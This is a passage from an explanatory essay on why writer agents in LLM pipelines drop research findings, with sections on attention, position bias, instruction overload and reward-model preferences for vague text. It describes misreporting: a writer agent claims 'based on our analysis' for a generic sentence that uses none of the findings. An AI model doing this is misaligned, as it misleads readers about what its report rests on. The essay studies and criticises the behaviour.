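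A larger count comes from debates, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and explanations, and revise. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, labelled 3,211 failed debates on medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other subjects. In 300 of them (9.3%), an agent had a relevant tool result or piece of evidence that it or the group ignored or did not share, so the count does not show how often evidence was shared and then ignored.

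The gap between 1.9% and 9.3% comes largely from the studies' different denominators. Pitre and colleagues assigned 15,087 labels, an average of nearly five per debate. The 300 cases are 2.0% of those labels, almost the same share as Cemri and colleagues found. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the categories and tasks differ. But comparing the published percentages directly would make ignored evidence seem five times as common in one study as in the other.

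Ignoring evidence also didn't reliably lead to a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates and found tool or evidence errors in 39% of them, compared with 38% of failed debates. Agents in failed debates more often did not recover from their mistakes (94%, compared with 37% in successful debates) and more often reached agreement in a faulty way (93%, compared with 51%).

This comparison covers all tool and evidence errors, including failed searches and invented support, so it doesn't show that ignoring results is harmless. The annotating model also had different instructions for the successful debates, so Pitre and colleagues interpret only large gaps. In addition, a debate needs only one correct answer, which agents can reach another way after ignoring a useful result, whereas a report that omits a finding is incomplete even if everything in it is correct.

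The same study also found evidence that agents do use much of what they receive. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several places, access to retrieved evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, a larger effect than any change to the team's structure. Neither this improvement nor the 9.3% transfers directly to a writer agent, because the debaters were open-weight models, some very small, and gave short answers.

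*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "observation neglect" for an agent that retrieves relevant information but fails to use it in later steps. The paper applies the term to agents that search for a specific fact. For agents that write long reports, its categories are unsupported claims, drift from the original goal, and failure to reconcile conflicting sources. None of these covers a report that simply leaves out an uncontested finding.

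None of these studies gives a general rate for writer agents. Huang and colleagues measured single research loops, Pitre and colleagues measured debates, and Cemri and colleagues counted failures across a mix of systems. A developer who wants the rate for a particular pipeline has to measure it in that pipeline.

### Teams that have the facts and still get the answer wrong

Agents also fail to combine information in tests that deliberately divide it among them. *Silo-Bench* (2026) gives each agent part of the data for a task, and the agents sometimes exchange enough information but still fail to combine it into a correct answer. *HiddenBench* divides the facts behind a decision among the members of a group, and the group does worse than a single agent that has all the facts. Both test group problem-solving rather than report writing, and in *HiddenBench* the group may also do worse because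 an agent never shares a fact it holds.

Each agent's first answer is on record in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, so they could track cases in which a minority of agents began with the correct answer. The group overrode that minority and finished with a wrong answer in 13.5% of all debates, and moved from a wrong majority to the minority's correct answer in only 5.8%.

Larger groups did worse on this measure. Three-agent groups overrode a correct minority in 11.4% of debates and adopted its answer in 7.9%, compared with 17.7% and 2.5% for seven-agent groups. Seven-agent groups recovered from a wrong majority about as often as smaller groups overall, so the extra agents mainly made it harder for a correct answer with little support to win.

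After agreeing too soon, agents ignored a tool result in 11.6% of debates, about 2.8 times the rate at the same stage in debates without early agreement. Pitre and colleagues caution that this order of events doesn't prove that early agreement caused agents to ignore the result. In a reporting pipeline, the closest parallel to such a tool result is a finding that only one agent holds, such as the analyst's warning about double counting.

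## Why findings in a long input go unused

Huang and colleagues' models left out items close to the main subject even when their reports had room for them. Tests of models on long inputs suggest three reasons why a writer agent might also leave out findings it has received. A lot of other text may surround the finding, the finding may share no wording with the task, or the writer may have too many demands to meet at once. In most of these tests, one model gets a question with a single right answer, so the tests are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in reports.

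### How a model draws on its input

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that write one token at a time. For each new token, a transformer draws on the earlier text through a calculation called attention. The current position gets a list of numbers called a query, and each token in the text gets two lists, a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the result. The weight on token i is

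a_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

Here q is the query, k_i is the token's key and d is the length of each of those lists. The sum runs over every token the model can draw on. The model then averages the values using these weights. It repeats this calculation many times, with different queries and keys, before it produces a token.

The weights always add up to 1, so more weight on one token means less for the others. Suppose one token's match score (the expression inside the exponential) is 3 higher than every other token's. Among 100 other tokens, it gets about 17% of the weight. Among 10,000, it gets 0.2%. Trained models can produce much larger differences in score, which is how they can find one sentence in a book. But nothing in the calculation guarantees that a given finding will get much weight while the model writes. Software can confirm that the findings fit in the context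 window, but that check doesn't measure how much weight they get.

A model can also misread text it uses, which may be why Chu and Shen's model got only 22 of 25 lookups right from a complete table.

### Length and position

Models tested in 2023 used the beginning and end of a long input much better than the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were passages on similar subjects that a search system had ranked as relevant. Moving the right passage from the edge of the input to the middle could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The model scored 88.3% with only the right passage and 56.1% with no passages. In the worst cases, it did worse with the full set of passages than with none.

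One explanation is that attention favours certain positions regardless of their content. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews evidence that tokens at both ends of the input get disproportionate weight, and that the first tokens absorb weight even when they are unimportant. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the middle's weaker influence follows from the structure of deep transformers and exists before any training. In its experiment, the middle weakened further relative to the end of the input over the first 100 training steps. Tests of finished models suggest that full training can remove most of this effect, at least in fairly short inputs, although the paper calls it inevitable.

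*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage test on newer models, with 500 questions in each of four languages and the passage containing the answer in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4's gap rose to 6.2 points in Arabic. Most models still did slightly better when the passage was at the start or end of the input. When the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering, their scores varied less across positions.

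These numbers may overstate the improvement since 2023. Li and colleagues filled the input with randomly chosen passages, which are easier to rule out than the closely related ones in the 2023 test. A writer agent's input looks more like the input in the 2023 test, because all the research notes concern the same subject.

Position can still matter a lot in other conditions. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a school-level maths problem among filler text with worked solutions and asked nine models to solve it. With the problem in the middle of an 8,000-token input, Kimi K2.5 solved 40%, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and one Qwen model 4%. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their scores when the problem appeared only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested were still 10 and 12 points below their end-only scores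 with the extra copy. The text in the middle was the task itself, so the closest parallel is a writer agent whose instructions sit between two blocks of research notes.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy falls as the input grows, even when the model retrieves the evidence perfectly. Adding more material may also improve accuracy very little. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 20 to 50, accuracy rose by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3.

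In the subscription example, the six findings come to 65 words, so neither length nor position should matter if the writer receives nothing else. If the findings arrive in order, each inside pages of notes, the 2023 pattern puts findings 3 and 4 (the price cut and the support response time) most at risk. However, *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured text near the end of the input, and often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. Such a model would be more likely to lose finding 1. Under either pattern, the warning about double counting should be the safest of the six because it comes last, so position is a poor explanation for its absence unless a lot of other text came after it.

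These position tests used single prompts, not pipelines with a separate writer. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites earlier work in which position had only a marginal effect in practical retrieval systems, where a search component selects passages and a model answers from them. This is some reason to expect small position effects in pipelines too, though answering a question from a few passages is easier than writing a report.

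### Findings that share no words with the task

A common test of long inputs hides one sentence in irrelevant text and asks about it. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, point out that models can often succeed by matching words in the question to words in the hidden sentence. Their benchmark removes those matches. In one example, the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character can't eat brandade. To connect the two, the model has to know that brandade contains fish. Without a shared word, the match between query and key has to come from learned associations like this one, which are probably weaker than word matches.

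*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) ran two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a question-answering task without this restriction. These are the percentages of correct answers by input length in tokens:

| Model and task | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
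| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B both scored about a ninth lower on QA-1 with the longest inputs than with the shortest. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by more than half and Qwen3-4B's by almost seven eighths.

The same study changed how the models handle position in computing attention. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on NoLiMa from 28.5% to 46.1%, so at least some of the failures came from failing to find the relevant sentence, not from being unable to make the inference. Even with the change, the score fell from 56.5% at 4,000 tokens to 29.1% at 32,000. Shortening the input with LLMLingua-2, a compression tool, reduced the average to 19.7%.

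Results for two small models may not hold for frontier models. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and required them to cite the lines behind each answer. In one test, the models had to answer a question using two facts scattered among unrelated ones. With 10,000 characters of input, every frontier model gave the right answer and cited the right lines at least 98% of the time.

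They extended this test and a version of NoLiMa to a million characters. Across their experiments, models cited incomplete evidence when an answer depended on two sentences, and they used evidence far less well when it contradicted what they had learned in training. A writer agent could have similar trouble with a surprising finding, which is often the one the reader most needs.

If the task is to explain why the business is losing customers, findings 1, 2 and 5 are clearly relevant because they mention customers who left. Finding 3 is that Halden cut its prices, which matters only to a writer that connects a rival's prices with departing customers. Finding 4 is about support and doesn't mention customers. Finding 6 is about duplicate accounts, and its only link to the task is the 6.8% figure in finding 1. This cause puts findings 3, 4 and 6 at risk of being ignored. Unlike position, it would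 explain why the warning was lost.

The losses of distant items in Huang and colleagues' retention test fit this explanation, though that test can't separate missed connections from sensible editing.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested a search component that feeds passages to a model, which is close to a two-stage pipeline. On a sample of 50 questions about news articles, the search was the limiting step. It found at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it found all the passages a question needed. Search by similarity, like a writer, can miss a finding that doesn't resemble the question, and the writer then never receives that finding.

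### Many demands at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested overload with a report-writing task called IFScale. The model has to write a professional business report and include between 10 and 500 specified words, each requested by its own instruction. A program then searches the report for the exact words. The researchers ran 20 models, five times at each number of instructions. These are the average percentages of words included for six of them:

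| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

A required word missing from the report counted as altered if the report contained a close variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability", and as omitted otherwise. With 500 required words, at least four in five of every model's errors were omissions. GPT-4o omitted about 14 words for each one it altered, and Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35.

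An LLM judge rated most models' reports about as coherent as before, even as the reports left out more of the required words. A reader would not be able to tell from the prose that anything was missing. Only o3's and o4-mini's reports became less coherent. With 500 required words on the list, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

Order mattered most at around 150 to 200 instructions, where models were more likely to miss words in the last third of the list than in the first. Above 300, the difference shrank as failures spread across the whole list.

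Newer models handle far more keywords. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 blog post by a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, reran the test and found that current frontier models included all 500 words. With a larger vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip. There were few runs, with only 56 calls to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the gains are too large for that to matter much.

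Keywords are unusually easy instructions, though, because they don't conflict with one another and a model can put each one almost anywhere. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested older open models on a different set of instructions and found that performance dropped at much lower counts. As the number of instructions rose from two to ten, the share followed fell from 56% to 39% for the weakest model and from 88% to 66% for the strongest. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions for agents that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and found that models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. It suggests splitting such tasks into smaller ones, which is an argument for writing a report section by section.

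### The writing brief against the findings

Suppose a writer agent receives forty findings and a brief that sets the tone, length, audience and format. That makes 44 requirements, and IFScale suggests a strong model can handle that many simple ones. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each included 99.6% of 50 keywords. But a finding is harder to include than a keyword, because the writer has to state the right number about the right thing, and sometimes a caveat as well.

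Even a writer that rarely drops a finding will often drop at least one out of forty. If it has a 98% chance of keeping each one, independently of the others, it keeps all forty in only about 45% of reports. It loses less than one finding per report on average, but a lost finding could be the warning.

It can also be impossible to meet all the demands at once. Finding 5 takes 15 words, so forty findings of that length would take 600, but the writer in the Strands Agents tutorial has a limit of 500. The writer then has to drop some findings or state them less precisely, and a brief that doesn't rank them leaves that choice to the model.

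IFScale also explicitly tells the model to include each keyword, whereas many pipelines give instructions only in the brief and pass the findings along as background material. This difference probably matters more than the count. A writer in such a pipeline can follow every instruction without using any of the findings. The writer's sentence in the subscription example would satisfy most briefs because it is short, professional in tone and easy for an executive to read.

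The number of demands on the writer should cause almost no loss of the six findings. Together with a four-part brief, they make only ten demands, and most models in IFScale included at least 98% of the keywords when asked for ten. With a longer list and a weaker model, findings 5 and 6 would be at greater risk because they come last, and the writer would be more likely to leave them out than to state them imprecisely.

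Different instructions in the brief could lead the writer to omit or blur different findings. A request for a confident tone discourages the writer from including finding 6, which casts doubt on the main figure. A request to avoid technical detail gives the writer a reason to leave out the 310 duplicate accounts. A tight word limit favours one general phrase over several exact figures, which would blur findings 1, 3, 4 and 5, much as in the example.

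Neither IFScale nor Arize's rerun tested this competition. Both gave one model a list of words and no research to report, so their scores measure how many explicit requests a model can satisfy, not what it does with evidence nobody told it to include.

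## Why the writer falls back on generic statements

A writer agent that leaves out a finding still has to produce a report of the expected length and shape, so it fills the space with other text. On a familiar topic, the model can supply that text from its training. Its training data will include many reports on why businesses lose customers, and many of them mention competition and service quality. In the subscription example, the model may therefore write what it expects such a report to contain instead of the six findings.

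### How much of an answer comes from training

In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) measured this competition in short written answers. They gave six models up to 50 single-fact sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked each model to use that information to describe the topic. They split every answer into separate claims, and a smaller model checked whether the supplied sentences supported each one. In English, the supported share levelled off at around 70% to 75% for most models, but reached only about 55% for two reasoning models, o3 and Qwen 3 235B. Unsupported claims became more common towards the end of an answer.

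Some of the unsupported claims may have been reasonable inferences, because the method counts any claim that the supplied sentences don't support. The score also ignores omissions. An answer that repeated three of 50 supplied facts and added one unsupported general remark would score 75%.

The models already knew facts about these Wikipedia topics, but no model has learned why this particular business is losing customers. What a writer agent adds from training will therefore tend to be about customer losses in general.

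Some prompts ask the writer to go beyond its sources. *ReportLogic* (2026), a study of the logical quality of research reports, includes a writing prompt that tells the model to use its own expertise as well as the retrieved documents, and to fill gaps in the documents from its own knowledge. The prompt also requires at least four complete sentences in every paragraph, so a writer whose only finding fits in one sentence has to write three more.

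### Measuring how much a sentence depends on the findings

To see how much a sentence owes to the findings, compare how likely the model is to write it with and without them:

dependence = log p(y | task, findings) − log p(y | task)

Here y is the sentence, p is the probability that the model gives it, and the logarithm is natural. A value near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the sentence without any research. These are invented probabilities for two sentences the writer might produce:

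| Sentence | With the findings | Without them | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Customer retention remains a challenge." | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| "Losses rose from 4.1% to 6.8% in a quarter." | 0.004 | 0.000001 | 8.3 |

The findings make the specific sentence 4,000 times as likely as it was without them, and the generic sentence only 1.1 times as likely. Even so, the generic sentence remains five times as likely as the specific one. A model that favours likely sentences can therefore write the generic one even when the findings have greatly changed its probabilities.

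Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. The model could also word finding 1 in other ways, so its total chance of reporting the finding is higher than 0.004. Most of the 8.3 would come from the two percentages, which are hard to guess without the research. But a sentence with high dependence can still be wrong. For example, "Losses fell from 6.8% to 4.1%" would also score well, since it uses the same numbers.

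The idea comes from research on dialogue. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) observed in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* that conversation models of the time tended to give safe replies such as "I don't know" whatever the user had written. They blamed the standard objective, which favors replies that are likely given the message, because a reply that suits almost any message scores well on it. They proposed using mutual information instead, which rewards a reply for its connection to the message, and reported more diverse and appropriate replies on two conversation datasets. The dependence measure above is the same kind of quantity, applied to one sentence and one set of findings.

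### Boosting the difference during writing

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, built this difference into the way a model chooses its words. Their method, context-aware decoding, changes the probability of each possible next token:

new p(y_t) ∝ p(y_t | c, x, y_<t) × [p(y_t | c, x, y_<t) / p(y_t | x, y_<t)]^α

In this formula, y_t is the next token, c is the supplied context, x is the task and y_<t is the text so far. The fraction in brackets shows how much the context raises the token's probability, and α sets how much weight that gets. When α is zero, the model writes as usual. Rescaling then makes the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1.

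The method works on tokens, but treating each invented sentence as a single choice shows roughly how strong its effect is. With α at 0.5, the generic sentence goes from 0.020 to 0.021 before rescaling, and the specific one goes from 0.004 to 0.253. This makes the specific sentence twelve times as likely as the generic one. Any α above about 0.2 would make it the more likely of the two.

On news summaries, context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score on an automatic check of factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8. For one article about an Irish actor's death, ordinary decoding added an age that the article did not give, while context-aware decoding named two of the programmes he was known for. Shi and colleagues also used documents in which a random name replaced the correct answer to a question. LLaMA-30B answered with that name 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% of the time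 with context-aware decoding.

The method needs two predictions for every token, one with the context and one without. It also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide. It can reduce accuracy too. On ordinary questions with unaltered documents, the larger of two FLAN-T5 models fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model's earlier training on that set of questions.

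Another weakness of the formula for a report writer is that it treats the context as one block. A report that repeated the rise to 6.8% in every paragraph would depend heavily on the context but could still omit the other five findings.

Later methods mostly try to apply the adjustment only where it helps. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts for each sentence whether the context conflicts with what the model learned in training, and varies the strength of the adjustment accordingly. *Accept or Repair* (2026) keeps the model's initial answer if the passage supports it and repairs it otherwise. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) treats the earlier methods as special cases of a wider family of formulas. All three focus on answers that conflict with a supplied passage, but the sentence about retention doesn't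 contradict anything.

### When a finding contradicts the model's training

Current models usually give the answer supplied in the prompt, even when it contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, each preceded by a sentence with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the supplied answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

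The models resisted the contradicting sentence more when they had already answered from memory. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. They also resisted more when the subject was well known, as measured by visits to its Wikipedia page. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the supplied answer for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular. The effect of answering first could matter in pipelines where the writer drafts an outline or a thesis before the research arrives, although Jeripity Venkata did not test that arrangement.

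The wording of the task had an even larger effect. Models instructed to answer only from the document followed it nearly every time, while those instructed to use their own knowledge followed it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. A prompt like the one in *ReportLogic*, which names both sources, leaves how much to use each up to the model.

Earlier studies disagreed about how often models keep their trained answer when the supplied text contradicts it. In one, models kept their answer about 47% of the time, and in another they followed the text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. In the first study, the experimenters swapped a name in an existing passage, so the remaining details still pointed to the original answer, while in the second they used passages written to support the new answer throughout. This suggests that a surprising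 number may influence a writer agent less when it is handed over alone than when it comes with its supporting details.

A finding that contradicts the model's training can also lose influence in a long context. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models rely more on their training as the context grows when the two disagree, which fits what Banerjee and colleagues found about contradicting evidence. Developers probably can't fix this by adjusting one part of the network. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews work in which a slight change in the conflict could make the parts of the attention mechanism that favour context switch roles with those that favour memory.

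A model that has to name a film's director must choose between the document and its memory. A report writer can instead make a generic statement, such as "customer retention remains a challenge", that contradicts neither source. These experiments don't test that option, so a model could follow its input 99% of the time on direct questions and still leave the same facts out of a report.

The six findings also don't contradict anything the model has learned about this business, though they could at most contradict its general expectations. Halden's price cut and the slow support fit a standard explanation of customer losses, and the writer in the example reduced both to stock phrases. A double count of 310 accounts isn't usually part of such an explanation, so a writer working from expectation has no stock phrase for it.

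### Training towards typical text

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use post-training to adjust this base model towards responses that people rate highly. Often they first use the ratings to train a reward model, which then scores responses automatically.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether those ratings favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from an existing rated set, matching answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer, the one to which a base model gave a higher probability, more helpful. The estimated weight of typicality in the ratings was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias.

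They then worked out what training on such ratings does. Writing w for the weight of typicality, the best policy under the usual training objective is

p_trained(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(r(y) / β), with γ = 1 + w/β

Here r is the response's real quality, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its base version. Any positive w makes γ greater than 1. If two responses are equally good, the r term cancels out and the exponent γ widens any gap between their probabilities in the base model. For example, if the base model is five times as likely to produce the generic sentence as an equally good specific one, a γ of 2 makes it 25 times as likely.

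Whether this produces context neglect depends on what the raters see. A rater who has the six findings should score the specific sentence higher, which could outweigh the bias. A rater who sees only the finished paragraph may consider the two sentences equally good and then prefer the more typical one. Typical text also isn't always generic. The base model's probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so if the findings make "6.8%" the most likely continuation, the same training will make it even more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested jokes, stories, simulated dialogue and questions with many valid answers, but not reports written from supplied evidence.

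*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about vagueness. For each of 100 questions, mostly about language-technology research, a model rewrote an answer to make many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. In one illustration, an answer that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and diabetes risk became a statement that exercise helps with weight and supports health. Four reward models chose between the versions. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs and preferred the vague version considerably more often than people did. Three commercial models acting as LLM judges showed a similar preference.

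The pressure towards vague text may come less from the raters than from the reward models that stand in for them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong and may therefore have been penalized less in the training data. Their experiment tested only the graders, so it doesn't show that a writer trained with these reward models would drop findings.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that models' outputs have narrowed. The study put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. The paper leaves the cause open and lists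 training data, post-training and contamination among the possibilities.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that responses to the same prompt will resemble each other anyway. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody collected human responses to the same requests, so it is hard to say how unusual the models are. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the question unresolved, though they don't dispute that outputs can concentrate on a few ideas. In their own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river.

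A more basic problem with this evidence is that repetition can occur without context neglect. A writer that correctly reported the rise from 4.1% to 6.8% in all 50 attempts would look highly repetitive. Context neglect means that the text stays the same when the findings change, and neither study of the Hivemind varied the findings behind a request.

Researchers also disagree about which part of training narrows the outputs. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the penalty that keeps a model close to its base version, which they say makes the model give too much weight to majority opinions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can make outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, though it accepts that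 training on preferences has reduced variety. On either account, the bias in the ratings would be only part of the cause.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, come closest to showing that post-training can weaken the prompt's influence. They trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. As training went on, the models chose the trained side more often by default and became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. In most of these failures, the model also couldn't recognise which answer matched the instruction, and further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. The training was deliberately one-sided and concerned values, so it doesn't reproduce how developers train a commercial model. If something similar happens with evidence, a writer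 trained heavily towards one style of report might respond less to findings that call for another.

The alternatives seem to survive post-training in ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues increased the variety of creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times just by asking for several responses with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this no better than asking for many answers at once. Both methods, though, draw out responses that a model rarely produces when asked for only one.

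### Vagueness as caution

A writer might also be vague because it has reason to doubt the findings. According to finding 6, the 6.8% figure may be too high. "Customer retention remains a challenge" would still be true after most corrections to that figure, so a careful author might prefer it to a number that could be wrong. Caution is unlikely to explain why other systems invent figures instead.

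Tao and colleagues found some support for the idea that models ignore supplied facts because they doubt them. When true facts in the context were replaced with false ones, the share of claims that came from the context fell by 2 to 11 percentage points in all six models. Tao and colleagues suggest that models notice false material and hesitate to rely on it. But the false facts also contradicted the models' training, so a model that simply preferred its own knowledge would have produced the same drop. Doubt also can't easily explain why 24% to 50% of the claims still came from somewhere else when every supplied fact was true.

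The invented sentence also omits the double counting, which is the reason for doubt and so what a cautious writer would most want to include. The writer also blurred the date and size of Halden's price cut, though the double counting casts no doubt on either. Caution doesn't require vague text. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) describes a research agent that estimates its confidence in what it writes, with lower values for speculative topics, so readers can see the doubt beside the claim. A writer agent could do much the same in a sentence: "Losses rose to 6.8%, but double counting may have inflated this figure."

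An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing only how reliable the findings appear and keeping their content fixed. Each version would need several runs because outputs vary.

| Change to the input | Expected if the writer is cautious | Expected if it falls back on typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the warning and mark the other findings as verified | It states them exactly | It stays vague |
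| Mark only the price cut as unconfirmed | It hedges or blurs the price cut and states the rest | It blurs much the same findings as before |
| Move the task to an unfamiliar topic, with equally reliable findings | Little change | It becomes more specific, because it has fewer stock sentences to use |

None of the studies above made this comparison with a report writer. The results could also be mixed, since a model might be vague by default and become vaguer when it reads a warning. If Bharadwaj and colleagues are right that vague claims drew fewer penalties in training, a model may have learned a habit that looks like caution but doesn't depend on the evidence. It would then stay vague even when every finding was marked as verified.

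## How phrases such as "based on our analysis" hide the omission

In the subscription example, the writer agent began its generic sentence with "Based on our analysis". Without those words, the manager might ask where the statement came from. With them, she seems to have an answer, though not one she can check. The phrase makes three claims:

| Claim | Status in the example |
|---|---|
| An analysis took place | True. The upstream agents produced six findings. |
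| The writer used the analysis | Unproven. The writer received the findings, but none appears intact in its sentence. |
| The statement follows from the analysis | Empty. "Service quality matters" would follow from almost any analysis, or from none. |

The phrase can pass a casual check because an analysis did take place. If the manager asked whether anyone had studied the data, the developer could show her the researcher's searches and the analyst's output, but neither would show that the writer had used that work.

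The word "our" adds to the confusion. In a consultant's report, it usually refers to a team whose members have discussed the work and can correct one another. The writer agent did none of the analysis and comes last in the pipeline, so the agents that produced the findings don't check its sentence against them. "Our research indicates" and "the data suggest" can mislead in the same way.

A more useful sentence would be "In the customer data, losses rose from 4.1% to 6.8% in a quarter, but the data include 310 accounts twice." It gives the finding, its value and its source. The manager can open the data, repeat the calculation and look for the duplicates, so she could find out if the sentence was wrong. She couldn't do that with "customer retention remains a challenge", because nothing in the data could disprove it.

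*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) separates the claims that a user takes on trust when an agent reports three emails from Alice about a deadline: that the agent opened the mailbox, that it found three messages, and that they are about the deadline. The user could settle most of the doubt by checking the inbox. A reader of "based on our analysis" has to extend the same trust, but has no number or topic to look up.

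### Why readers accept the phrase

No published experiment appears to have tested the phrase "based on our analysis", so any estimate of its effect has to rely on studies of related signals, such as citations, displayed reasoning and confident wording.

When a human analyst writes "based on our analysis", readers reasonably take it as a sign of diligence, because she would risk her reputation by claiming work she hadn't done. A language model can write the same phrase without that risk, whether or not it used the findings.

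Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the closest test of whether a stock claim about process affects trust. They showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults, who rated how much they trusted the answers. Some participants also saw Google's explanation of how its system works, including the claim that high-quality web results reduce errors. On average, the explanation didn't change trust, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The phrase "based on our analysis" may work differently because writers use it to vouch for a particular statement, whereas Google's explanation described the system in general.

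Links to references raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect varied by subject and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) also found that citations raised trust, and that one citation raised it as much as five. The 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and rated the answers. They checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, even though hovering the mouse over a citation counted as a check. However, they rated answers with randomly chosen citations lower than answers with valid ones, which seems to conflict with Li and Aral's result. The random citations came from other people's questions, so they may have looked more out of place than Li and Aral's invalid links.

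A vague reference to an analysis probably reassures readers less than a citation does, but it also doesn't name a specific source that could look wrong to them.

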